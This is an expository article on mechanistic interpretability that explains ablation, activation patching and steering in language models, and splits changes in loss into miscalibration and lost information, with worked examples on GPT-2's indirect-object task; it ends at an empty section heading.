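# Lost information and miscalibration in ablated, patched and steered networks

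## Interventions on a network and how their effects are scored

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network reaches its answers by studying its internal parts. Its most common experiment resembles a lesion study in brain science. Researchers disable or alter one part while the network runs and measure how much worse the network does. They usually measure this with the loss, a number that falls as the network gives the right answer a higher probability. If removing a part raises the loss, the part evidently mattered to the result, but it is harder to tell from the rise what the part does.

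*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Researchers silenced five selected attention heads, small components that move information between words, and the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 40.6 percentage points. Silencing five randomly chosen heads lowered the score by about 6 points.

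A drop in performance can show that a network needs a component without showing what it needs the component for. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models on six tasks. For each task, they zeroed the outputs of the components that an automated method rated most important. On most tasks, this reduced accuracy more than zeroing a random set of the same size and make-up. But zeroing the components chosen for a different task did nearly as much harm. Zeroing a task's own set reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more under one selection method, and by 5.4 more under another. The sets for different tasks overlapped heavily.

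The score adds a difficulty of its own, which only becomes visible on the way from a prompt to a loss.

### From a prompt to a loss

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a vector (a list of numbers) that passes through the layers in order. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added.

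Attention heads and MLP blocks add to the stream. An attention head reads from the streams of the current and earlier tokens and adds the result to the current token's stream. An MLP block works on one token's stream at a time and contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream and adds its own vector, scaled by the strength of the response. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas for this. Activations are the values that these components take on a given input.

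After the last layer comes the final normalization. In its older form, LayerNorm, it turns the stream vector z into

LayerNorm(z) = γ ⊙ (z − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of z, γ and β are vectors fixed in training, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Either way, the divisor depends on everything in the stream, so removing one component can change the size at which all the others reach the output.

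The remaining steps, in the order that *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) gives them, are short. An unembedding matrix converts the normalized vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits ℓ into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(ℓ(i)) / Σ exp(ℓ(j))

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss is then −ln p(correct token), averaged over many prompts. A probability of one half for the correct token costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6.

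Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number keeps the candidates in the same order but changes their probabilities. A factor above one shifts probability towards the top candidate, and a factor below one makes the probabilities more even.

### Ways of changing a part

An intervention is any change that a researcher makes to a network's internal values while it runs. A standard test case is the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model continues with "John". Li and Janson (2024) use this prompt in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* with GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named it indirect object identification, and traced it to 26 attention heads. A few of these,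 the name mover heads, are near the end of the network and copy the name that appears only once towards the output, so on this prompt they favour "John".

Ablation replaces the head's output with a value that does not depend on the current prompt. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary, since later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant background, and they found the results noisy. They preferred mean ablation, which uses the head's average output over many prompts. Averaging removes the name John but keeps information common to all those prompts, such as the fact that a name comes next.

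The choice of prompts to average over matters because mean ablation deletes the information that varies across them and keeps what is constant, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the task's own sentences would have preserved the signal that one name occurs twice.

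How much the results of zero and mean ablation differ depends on the model. In the Llama experiment with five heads, mean ablation lowered the maths score by 36.3, close to the 40.6 for zero ablation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods across grammar tests and finds that their accuracy drops correlate at 0.988 or above in most of its models, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2. The models with high correlations have average activations close to zero, so the two replacements are nearly the same. GPT-2's averages are often far from zero, and much of the classic work on circuits used GPT-2.

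Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt chosen at random, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the park, Alice gave the ring to". The inserted output favours "Bob". Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement from a modified version of the current prompt, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave the apple to". The grammar and word positions stay the same, but the sentence no longer singles out one name as the answer. Li and Janson point out that this replacement still carries some information about the current prompt, because the two prompts share most of their words. They propose optimal ablation, which replaces the head's output with the constant that gives the lowest loss.

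Patching, in the strict sense, replaces a component's value with the one it takes on another chosen input, so counterfactual ablation is a form of patching. Many papers use the word more loosely. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB* that "activation patching" also covers zeroing and added noise, and Miller and colleagues use it interchangeably with resample ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe a typical case in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of an MLP block, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the block's output replaced by the saved one, and compares the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". If the logit of "Paris" rises, the block carried information about the landmark. If the saved output came from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the experiment would test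 for information about the prompt's language instead.

Steering adds to the stream without overwriting it. The researcher picks a direction v, a strength c and a layer, and changes the activation h at that layer to h + c·v. Because the weights don't change, *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classes steering as a reversible way of adapting a model. In an example from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), v is the activations on "Love" minus those on "Hate" at layer 6, and c is 5. Given "I hate you because", the unaltered model continued with "you are a liar" and the steered model with "you are the best person in my life".

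### Five scores and a change of scale

Having altered the network, the researcher has to put a number on the effect. Five scores are in common use.

The loss against the correct answer is the cross-entropy just defined. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the altered network with the original and can be computed without knowing the correct answer. If P is the original network's distribution over next tokens and Q is the altered network's, the divergence is Σ P(i) ln(P(i)/Q(i)), which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer, here "John" minus "Mary". Probability means the probability of the correct answer. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the network ranks the correct answer first.

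Even on an unaltered network, these scores give different impressions of how well it performs. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on their task. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) converts an average of about 3.5 into odds of e^3.5, or 33 to 1, in favour of the right name. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, but gave it an average probability of 49 percent because many other words could continue the sentence.

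The scores also respond differently to a change of scale. Suppose the only possible continuations are "John" (the correct one), "Mary" and "them", with logits of 3, 1 and 0. Multiplying all three logits by a constant gives the following.

| Score | Original | All logits halved | All logits doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss against the true answer | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
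| Logit difference, John minus Mary | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Probability of John | 84% | 63% | 98% |
| John ranked first (accuracy) | yes | yes | yes |

Rescaling the logits leaves only accuracy unchanged. The logit difference keeps its sign but grows or shrinks by exactly the factor applied. Researchers often report it as a percentage of the original network's difference, but this does not remove the effect of rescaling, because the intervention rescales only the altered run. Halving the logits therefore gives a score of 50 percent. The KL divergence increases whether the output distribution becomes sharper or flatter than the original, so in the last column it is at its highest while the loss is at its lowest. Whether the loss and the probability of the correct answer improve or worsen depends on whether the network's top answer is correct. Had "Mary" been the correct answer, halving the logits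 would have improved the loss from 2.17 to 1.46, and doubling them would have worsened it to 4.02.

Researchers have mostly chosen between these scores on other grounds. Heimersheim and Nanda favour the logit difference because components add to it roughly in proportion to what they write. Probability distorts these contributions. In their example, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In their altered prompts, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. They detected one such head with the logit difference but not with probability.

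The preferred score, the logit difference, also has a weakness, which Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge. When the network starts out favouring the wrong answer, the logit difference is negative, so any damage that flattens the output raises it towards zero and looks like an improvement. Accuracy is unaffected by pure rescaling, but it is coarse because it ignores any change too small to alter which answer comes first.

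### Confidence and calibration

The scale of the logits determines how confident the network's predictions are, and this confidence can be right or wrong independently of the predictions. A language model is well calibrated if the tokens it gives a 70 percent probability actually come next 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

Calibration is different from knowledge. In a city where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says "50 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which days will be wet. Suppose a second forecaster says 99 percent on half the days and 1 percent on the rest, and it rains on 70 percent of the "99" days and 30 percent of the "1" days. These forecasts separate wetter days from drier ones, but their average cross-entropy is 1.39, twice the first forecaster's 0.69. If the second forecaster had said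 70 and 30 instead, the loss would have been 0.61. A listener who has learned to read "99" as 70 and "1" as 30 can get that lower loss from the original forecasts.

Some components may mainly affect a network's confidence. Besides the name mover heads, Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that make the correct name less likely. They speculate that these heads help the model hedge and so avoid a very high loss on the prompts it gets wrong. If so, removing one could raise the loss by making the network overconfident, even if the output still distinguished the prompts as well as before.

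An intervention can raise the loss for two reasons. The output may have lost information, so that prompts that call for "John" and prompts that call for "Mary" now lead to outputs that are harder to tell apart, and no reinterpretation of the probabilities can restore the distinction. Or the output may separate the prompts as well as before, but with probabilities that are now too high or too low. The raw loss doesn't show which of these happened, or whether both did.

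## Splitting a loss into missing information and miscalibration

In a simplified version of the prompts about Mary and John, the only answers are "John" and "Mary", each correct on half of the prompts. The original network ranks the correct name first on 90 percent of the prompts and always gives its top-ranked name a probability of 90 percent, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its average loss is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.325 nats. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

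Suppose that two interventions damage this network. The first produces network A by multiplying the gap between the two logits by four, from 2.20 to 8.79, which raises the probability of the preferred name to 99.98 percent. The ranking on every prompt stays the same, so network A is still right on 90 percent of the prompts, but the loss on each mistake rises from 2.30 to 8.79, and the average loss rises to 0.879. The second produces network B, which ranks the correct name first on only 70 percent of the prompts and gives its preferred name a probability of 70 percent. Its average loss is 0.611.

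A has a higher raw loss than B, but dividing A's logits by 4 restores the original output exactly, including its loss of 0.325. No correction of this kind helps B, because B always gives 70 percent to either "John" or "Mary", and the name it favors is correct 70 percent of the time.

A's output can be turned into B's by swapping the two names at random on a quarter of the prompts and setting the probability to 70 percent. The result is statistically the same as B's output, and no procedure can reverse the change. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, calls one forecasting scheme "sufficient" for another when the first can be used to imitate the second in this way. Bröcker warns that a score can still rank the better-informed scheme lower if its probabilities are unreliable, as A's are here.

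### The decomposition

Write S for the network's output, a list of probabilities, and Y for the correct answer. Collect all the prompts on which the network gives one particular output s, and let c(i) be the share of them on which answer i is correct. The average loss on this group is

−Σ c(i) ln s(i) = Σ c(i) ln(c(i)/s(i)) − Σ c(i) ln c(i)

The right-hand side only adds and subtracts the same quantity, Σ c(i) ln c(i). Its first part is the KL divergence from the observed frequencies c to the output s, and its second part is the entropy of c, the uncertainty that those frequencies leave. Averaging over all the groups gives

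raw loss = E[KL(C‖S)] + H(Y|S)

where C stands for P(Y|S), the true probabilities of the answers given the output. The first term is the calibration error. It is zero only when the output probabilities match the frequencies. The second term is the refinement error, the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows the output. Network A's loss of 0.879 consists of 0.554 of calibration error and 0.325 of refinement error. Network B's 0.611 is all refinement error. Nothing in the derivation depends on how a network arrives at its output, so it holds for an altered network as well as for an intact one.

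The refinement error also equals H(Y) − I(Y;S). H(Y) is the base-rate loss, which here is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. I(Y;S) is the mutual information, the average amount by which seeing the output reduces uncertainty about the answer. The outputs of the original network and of A each carry 0.368 nats of information about the answer, and B's output carries 0.082.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives another way to split the refinement error, as I(Y;X|S) + H(Y|X), where X is the input, here the prompt. The first term is the information about the answer that the prompt contains and the output lacks. The second is the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal reader of the whole prompt, which no intervention on the network can change. An intervention therefore raises the refinement error by exactly the amount of information about the answer that it removes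 from the output. In one of the paper's examples, similar to the forecaster who says "50 percent" every morning, the true probability is 0.9 for half of the inputs and 0.1 for the other half. A constant prediction of one half loses all 0.368 nats of information that the input carries about the answer.

Weather forecasters first worked out this split for the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) splits the score into three terms: the uncertainty of the events, the reliability of the forecasts and their resolution. Reliability corresponds to calibration error, and uncertainty minus resolution corresponds to refinement error. In 1982, DeGroot and Fienberg extended the split to every proper score for events with two outcomes. A score is proper if a forecaster gets the best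 expected score by stating the true probabilities. Bröcker extended the split to any finite number of outcomes, which covers a language model's vocabulary.

In *Why hydrological forecasts should be evaluated using information theory*, Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen (2010) describe the resolution term of cross-entropy as correct information and the reliability term as wrong information, which calibration can reduce. They also point out that the Brier score's reliability term has an upper limit, while the cross-entropy version can become infinite if an outcome forecast with zero probability occurs. A change in logit scale can therefore outweigh everything else in a cross-entropy score.

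### The best possible relabelling

The calibration error can also be defined without mentioning frequencies. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prove that for any proper loss

refinement error = min over g of Risk(g∘f)

calibration error = Risk(f) − min over g of Risk(g∘f)

Here f is the network, Risk is its expected loss, and g is any function that converts one list of probabilities into another. The best g replaces each output with the true frequencies of the answers among inputs that receive that output. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* writes Murphy's terms in a similar form, with reliability as the score of the issued forecasts minus the score of the recalibrated ones. The theorem lets a researcher estimate the decomposition by fitting a correction to the output and measuring how far the loss falls. Berta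 and colleagues use the loss after temperature scaling as a practical estimate of refinement error.

"Any function" covers more than changes of confidence. Suppose that a patch reverses the original network's preferences, so that it gives 90 percent to the name it used to give 10 percent. It is now right on one prompt in ten, and its loss is 2.083. Swapping the names back returns the loss to 0.325, so the whole rise counts as calibration error. Temperature scaling can't make this repair because it never reorders the answers. At best, it flattens the output until the loss approaches 0.693. In this decomposition, "miscalibration" therefore includes every fault that a relabelling could undo, not just too much or too little confidence, as in ordinary speech.

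A real language model's output over tens of thousands of tokens may differ slightly for every prompt. Each group then contains a single prompt, and an unrestricted g could map each output to the answer for that prompt. Weijs and colleagues treat the decomposition as meaningful only with enough data to estimate the frequencies. Berta and colleagues restrict g to a small family of functions, because searching over all functions on a finite sample would overfit drastically. The exact refinement error is a property of the whole distribution of prompts, but any reported estimate of it depends on the family chosen.

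### Reading a change in loss

The decomposition holds before and after an intervention, so the change in raw loss is the change in calibration error plus the change in refinement error. The table includes the earlier cases and adds a network that ignores the prompt and always assigns "John" a probability of 99 percent.

| Network | Raw loss | Calibration error | Refinement error | Information about the answer |
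|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| A: logit gap multiplied by four | 0.879 | 0.554 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| B: right on 70 percent | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| Names reversed | 2.083 | 1.758 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Always 99 percent "John" | 2.308 | 1.614 | 0.693 | 0 |

No refinement error in the table can exceed the base-rate loss of 0.693, because one permitted relabelling replaces every output with the base rates and so achieves that loss. If a raw loss is higher than the base-rate loss, at least the difference must be calibration error. A researcher who knows only that A's loss is 0.879 can therefore conclude, without fitting any correction, that at least 0.186 of it is miscalibration.

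By the same reasoning, missing information can raise the loss by at most 0.368 nats, which is all the information the original output carried. In the last row of the table, the output has lost all of that information, but most of the 1.983 rise in loss comes from the network assigning too much probability to "John".

The ceiling depends on the set of prompts. With a hundred equally common names instead of two, the base-rate loss would be ln 100, or 4.61, and missing information could account for a much larger rise in loss. A loss below the ceiling may come from either missing information or miscalibration. For example, multiplying the original's logit gap by 2.77 gives a loss of 0.611, the same as B's, with no information lost.

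An intervention can also lower the loss while destroying information, if the network was miscalibrated to begin with. Suppose A is the network under study and an ablation turns it into B. The loss falls from 0.879 to 0.611, so the ablated component looks harmful. But the refinement error has risen by 0.286, and the loss falls only because the calibration error has fallen by 0.554.

How often the original network is miscalibrated depends on how it was trained. In their survey of earlier work, Berta and colleagues say that models are often well calibrated after a single pass over a large dataset, but tend to lose that calibration when fine-tuned for particular tasks.

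Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* that ablation can improve calibration. They sorted a model's answers to multiple-choice questions by whether each was correct and whether its probability reached one half. They looked for attention heads that sustain the confident errors, and for heads that contribute nothing to the confident correct answers. Zeroing a few of these heads, typically six to eight, lowered the cross-entropy of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B on five benchmarks while accuracy held steady.

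Better calibration is the natural explanation when accuracy holds steady, but accuracy is too coarse a measure to prove that the refinement error stayed the same. Ren and colleagues also report a lower expected calibration error, a common measure that groups predictions into bins and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. However, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, show that binned measures can favour a less informative predictor. On a finite sample, a predictor that always outputs one half can score better than one that outputs the true probability for every case, because pooling all the cases averages out the noise. An ablation that wiped out information could therefore lower the binned error too. For a related reason, Foster and Hart (2022) favour judging expertise by the full Brier score, because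 a forecaster can always make the calibration score arbitrarily small. Comparing the network's recalibrated loss before and after the ablation would be a more direct test of whether the refinement error changed.

A shift in confidence also doesn't show what a component is for. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measures how each attention head affects the entropy of a model's output. Most heads lower it, but head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small raises it, as do other "negative heads", which work against the model's leading answer. This fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion that such heads help the model hedge. But the paper also offers another theory, that negative heads form to suppress naive copying of earlier words, which would make their effect on calibration a by-product.

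### Expertise and confidence in a Gaussian model

In these examples the size of each error was set by hand. Berta and colleagues analyse a simple model in which both errors follow from the geometry of the network's weights. The input x is a vector from one of two equally common classes. In the first class x has a normal distribution with mean μ, in the second with mean −μ, and both have the same covariance matrix Σ. The ideal predictor computes the logit w\*·x, with w\* = 2Σ⁻¹μ, and converts it into a probability. The network under study uses some other weight vector w. Two numbers describe it:

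confidence: ‖w‖ = √(wᵀΣw)

expertise: a = wᵀΣw\* / ‖w‖

Confidence is the length of w, adjusted for the spread of the data. Expertise depends on how closely the direction of w matches that of w\*, and does not change with the length of w.

The network's logit t = w·x has a normal distribution within each class, with standard deviation ‖w‖ and mean a‖w‖/2 in the first class and −a‖w‖/2 in the second. Dividing one bell curve by the other and taking the logarithm gives the true log-odds of the first class for a given t:

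true log-odds = (a/‖w‖) · t

The best relabelling multiplies the logit by a/‖w‖, which is temperature scaling with a temperature of ‖w‖/a. The corrected logit, and therefore the refinement error, depends only on the expertise. The calibration error is zero when confidence equals expertise. A network is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its expertise and underconfident if its confidence is lower.

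These values make the model easier to compare with networks A and B. At an error rate of 10 percent, expertise is 2.56, and if confidence is also 2.56, the loss is 0.240. Making w four times as long raises the loss to 0.514, and a temperature of 4 brings it back to 0.240. At an error rate of 30 percent, expertise is 1.05, and the loss with matching confidence is 0.572.

The loss of 0.240 is lower than the 0.325 of the two-answer example, although both networks err on 10 percent of inputs. The Gaussian network's confidence varies from input to input, so its output also separates easy cases from hard ones, which accuracy does not measure. The order of the damaged networks has also changed, and the overconfident one now has a lower raw loss than the one that has lost information. Its loss stays below the base-rate loss of 0.693, so comparing it with that ceiling does not reveal the miscalibration.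 Raw loss can therefore rank the two kinds of damage in either order, even when the error rates and the fourfold change of scale are the same.

In this model, an ablation that only lengthens or shortens w changes confidence, and one that turns w away from w\* reduces expertise. A real ablation could easily do both. The result is exact only when the model is symmetric. With unbalanced or off-centre classes, as Berta and colleagues note, the correction also needs an added constant, and with more than two classes it needs a matrix. An ablation that pushes every output towards "John" would break the symmetry. Temperature scaling alone would then leave some calibration error, which a researcher could mistake for missing information.

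### Information about the answer or about the original network

So far Y has been the true answer. But a researcher who wants to explain a network may care less about whether its answers are right than about why it gives them. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) draws this distinction for circuits, the subsets of components that researchers propose to explain how a network does a task. It separates a circuit's score on the task from its faithfulness, the extent to which the circuit replicates the full model's behaviour.

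The decomposition serves both purposes if Y changes. To measure information about the original network, draw Y at random from the original's output distribution P on each prompt. H(Y|X) is then the average entropy of the original's own output, which no intervention on the altered copy can affect. Subtracting it from both sides of Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's identity leaves

E[KL(P‖Q)] = E[KL(C‖Q)] + I(Y;X|Q)

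where Q is the altered network's output and C is now the average of P over all prompts that lead to the same Q. The KL divergence from the original, one of the five common scores, therefore has the same two parts as the loss. A relabelling of Q could remove the first part. The second is information about the original's behaviour that Q no longer carries.

The two choices of Y would give the same results if the original's probabilities were the true probabilities given the prompt. Otherwise, an intervention can lower the refinement error under one choice and raise it under the other. Take the original network that is right on 90 percent of the prompts, and suppose that an intervention removes whatever causes its mistakes, so that the altered output always identifies the correct name. With the true answer as Y, the refinement error falls from 0.325 to zero. With an answer drawn from the original's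 output as Y, it rises to 0.471, because the altered output no longer shows on which prompts the original favoured the wrong name. Given the correct name, the drawn answer matches it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and the entropy of an 82–18 split is 0.471 nats. The altered output has therefore lost 0.146 nats of information about the original's answers.

The calibration terms can disagree too. Suppose the original is the overconfident network A, and an ablation lowers its probabilities to an accurate 90 percent. The loss against the true answer falls by 0.554, while the KL divergence from the original rises from zero to 0.104. No information is missing by either measure, but the ablation removes miscalibration relative to the true answer and introduces it relative to the original.

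Published circuits show a similar conflict. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested four circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, replacing everything outside each circuit with mean values and comparing only the logits of the two names. The circuits chose the same name as the model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of those it got wrong. With two names to choose from, a circuit that fails to reproduce an error gives the correct answer, so on these prompts the circuits were worse accounts of the model because they did better at the task. This failure has little effect on an average over all prompts because the model rarely makes mistakes on this task. It made 225 in one test set of 26,000 prompts. The circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand recovered 96 percent of the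 model's logit difference but reproduced 15 percent of its errors.

Narrow margins could explain part of the gap, since any small disturbance would flip an answer that the model had only just reached, but they don't explain all of it on this task. When Zhang and colleagues compared the model's errors with correct answers that it had reached by equally narrow margins, a gap remained in every configuration. Recalibrating the circuits' outputs by shifting the logits or the decision threshold could match the model's overall error rate, but it did not consistently recover the prompts on which the model fails. Restoring omitted attention heads worked much better. With heads added back at 63 positions, the hand-traced circuit reproduced 75.1 percent of the errors on a separate test set, up from 14.2 percent, and its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. So for most of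 these errors, the circuit's output lacked information about the model that the omitted heads had supplied.

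## Deleted information and misleading replacement values

The refinement error measures what is missing from a network's output. An ablation can also remove information from the ablated component and from activations elsewhere in the network. Suppose a researcher replaces the output of a name mover head with a constant on the prompt about Mary and John. The head's output now contains nothing about the prompt. The stream at the word "John" still contains the name, but the model computes its prediction only from the stream at the last word. If no other head copies the name there, the output stops favouring "John".

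### What the remaining activations still contain

The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, states that computing on data cannot add information to it. For any function t,

I(t(Z);Y) ≤ I(Z;Y)

Let R be the streams that a head reads and A the value it computes from them. Anyone who knows R can work out A, so A adds nothing to R:

I(Y;A,R) = I(Y;R)

Ablating the head leaves R intact because earlier layers have already computed it, so the head held no information about the answer that the rest of the network lacked. Similarly, Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a given neuron's value almost exactly.

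The inequality also applies to the altered network's output S, which depends only on R and the inserted constant. S can contain no more information about the answer than R does, but it can contain far less. Suppose that R holds two independent fair bits, and the answer is "John" when they match and "Mary" when they differ. Component A computes whether they match, and a single linear step turns the activations into logits. The loss can be close to zero while A is intact. Fixing A at a constant leaves the two bits in R, and they still determine the answer, but no linear step can then do better than giving each name a probability of 50 percent, for a loss of 0.693.

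So an ablation loses information only relative to something that has to use it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this exact. They start from a predictive family V, the set of predictors that an observer is able to use, and define

H_V(Y|Z) = inf over f in V of E[−ln f[Z](Y)]

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z)

The first quantity is the lowest loss any member of the family can reach when it sees Z. The second is how much lower that loss is than the lowest loss without Z. The definition also requires that the observer can ignore Z. If V contains every function, I_V is the ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors, the two bits in the example carry no usable information about the answer, even though they carry 0.693 nats of mutual information about it. A carries 0.693 nats of both mutual and usable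 information.

Usable information does not obey the data processing inequality, because computation can create it. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. In Shannon's sense the messages contain the opponent's plans in full, but a reader without the key learns nothing from them until they are decrypted. A component in a network can likewise make information usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, the usable information that one variable adds to what another already offers. In the two-bit example, A adds no mutual information with the answer once R is known, but it adds 0.693 nats of usable information.

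Apart from the condition about ignoring Z, several of the losses already defined differ only in their choice of family. The network's own later layers, with their weights frozen, form a family with one member, so the family's lowest loss is the raw loss. Adding a free temperature gives the loss after temperature scaling, and allowing every relabelling of the output gives the refinement error. A probe trained directly on intermediate activations belongs to a still wider family, and may recover information that no relabelling of the output can.

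### Deletion and spoofing

Replacing an activation removes the original value and gives later layers a new one to compute with. Li and Janson therefore distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the prompt that later computation would have used. *Spoofing* is the insertion of information that misleads later computation. The inserted information can make the model respond as it would to a different prompt, or it can be inconsistent with the other activations, so that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training and produce incoherent values.

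Suppose a network relies on a single component to distinguish between two equally common names, and always gives the right one a probability of 99 percent. If the later layers responded to the component's removal by giving each name 50 percent, the loss would be 0.693. Resample ablation replaces the component's value with its value from another prompt. Half the time that prompt has the other answer, and the network gives 99 percent to the wrong name, so the average loss is 2.31. The refinement error is 0.693 in both cases because neither output depends on the current prompt. The extra 1.61 under resample ablation is calibration error. In Li and Janson's version of this example, the network is completely certain, so inserting a value from a prompt with the other answer makes the loss infinite.

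Zero, which Wang and colleagues call arbitrary, can mislead in the same way. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a scale for checking. They pair each prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer and give any replacement value v a dose

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the component's values on the two prompts and Δ is the partner's value minus the prompt's own. A dose of +1 is the original value, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is the partner's value.

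If a neuron's value is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on a true statement and +2 on a false one. Both prompts end up on the "false" side, twice as far from the midpoint as either original value. Setting it to its mean works better. If true and false statements are equally common, the mean is 2, which gives a dose of zero on both. If three quarters of the statements are true, the mean is 2.5, so a true statement keeps half its signal and a false statement gets half the signal of a true one.

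Ahmad and colleagues tested the scale on true-or-false judgements in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the preference for the right verdict. They set these neurons to a series of doses and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and other directions. Of the 68 contributions that changed reliably with the dose, 52 rose as the signal weakened and 16 fell. Straight lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the half doses, explaining 65 to 91 percent of the variance depending on the model. The response levelled off past −1.

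Two ablations of the same neuron can therefore cause different downstream responses, depending on the dose each gives. Even a dose of zero doesn't delete all the information, because the midpoint differs from one pair of prompts to the next and so still carries whatever the two prompts in a pair have in common.

### Optimal ablation

To isolate deletion, Li and Janson look for the replacement that does the least additional harm. They call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt. Zero, mean and resample ablation all qualify, but counterfactual ablation does not. Their measure of damage is the ablation loss gap, the average KL divergence from the original network's output. For a constant replacement a, the gap is

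g(a) = E[KL(M(X) ‖ M(X,a))]

where M(X) is the original output and M(X,a) is the output with the component set to a. Optimal ablation uses the constant a\* that makes g as small as possible.

No other total ablation can have a smaller gap. The proof takes four steps.

1. Any total ablation inserts some value A′, possibly random, that is independent of the prompt X.
2. Consider only the runs in which A′ happens to equal a. Independence means that these runs have the usual mix of prompts, so their average divergence is g(a).
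3. The gap over all runs is the average of these values, E[g(A′)].
4. Every g(a) is at least g(a\*), so their average is too.

The second step fails for counterfactual ablation, where the inserted value is paired with particular prompts. Such a replacement can pass on useful information, so its gap could be smaller than that of the best constant.

All total ablations delete everything the component held about the prompt, so Li and Janson conclude that any gap in excess of optimal ablation's must be due entirely to spoofing. The optimal gap may still include some spoofing, since a component that normally conveys strong and exact information may have no value that expresses uncertainty. The optimal gap is therefore an upper limit on the harm done by deletion.

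The measurements covered all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Gradient descent, starting from the mean, set a separate constant for each position in the prompt.

| Ablation | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
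| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing makes up nearly nine tenths of the gap measured with zero ablation and two thirds of the gap measured with mean ablation. The last column compares how the methods rank the components. Counterfactual ablation changes only the names in the prompt, so its replacements conflict little with the other activations, and Li and Janson consider it the best of the earlier measures of deletion. Optimal ablation's ranking is the closest to that of counterfactual ablation, and optimal ablation doesn't need a matched prompt for every example.

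Even counterfactual ablation seems to replace some components' values with misleading ones. Its average gap is more than eight times that of optimal ablation, although it preserves part of the information. The two gaps are nearly equal for the median component, so a minority of components must produce most of the difference.

### Massive activations

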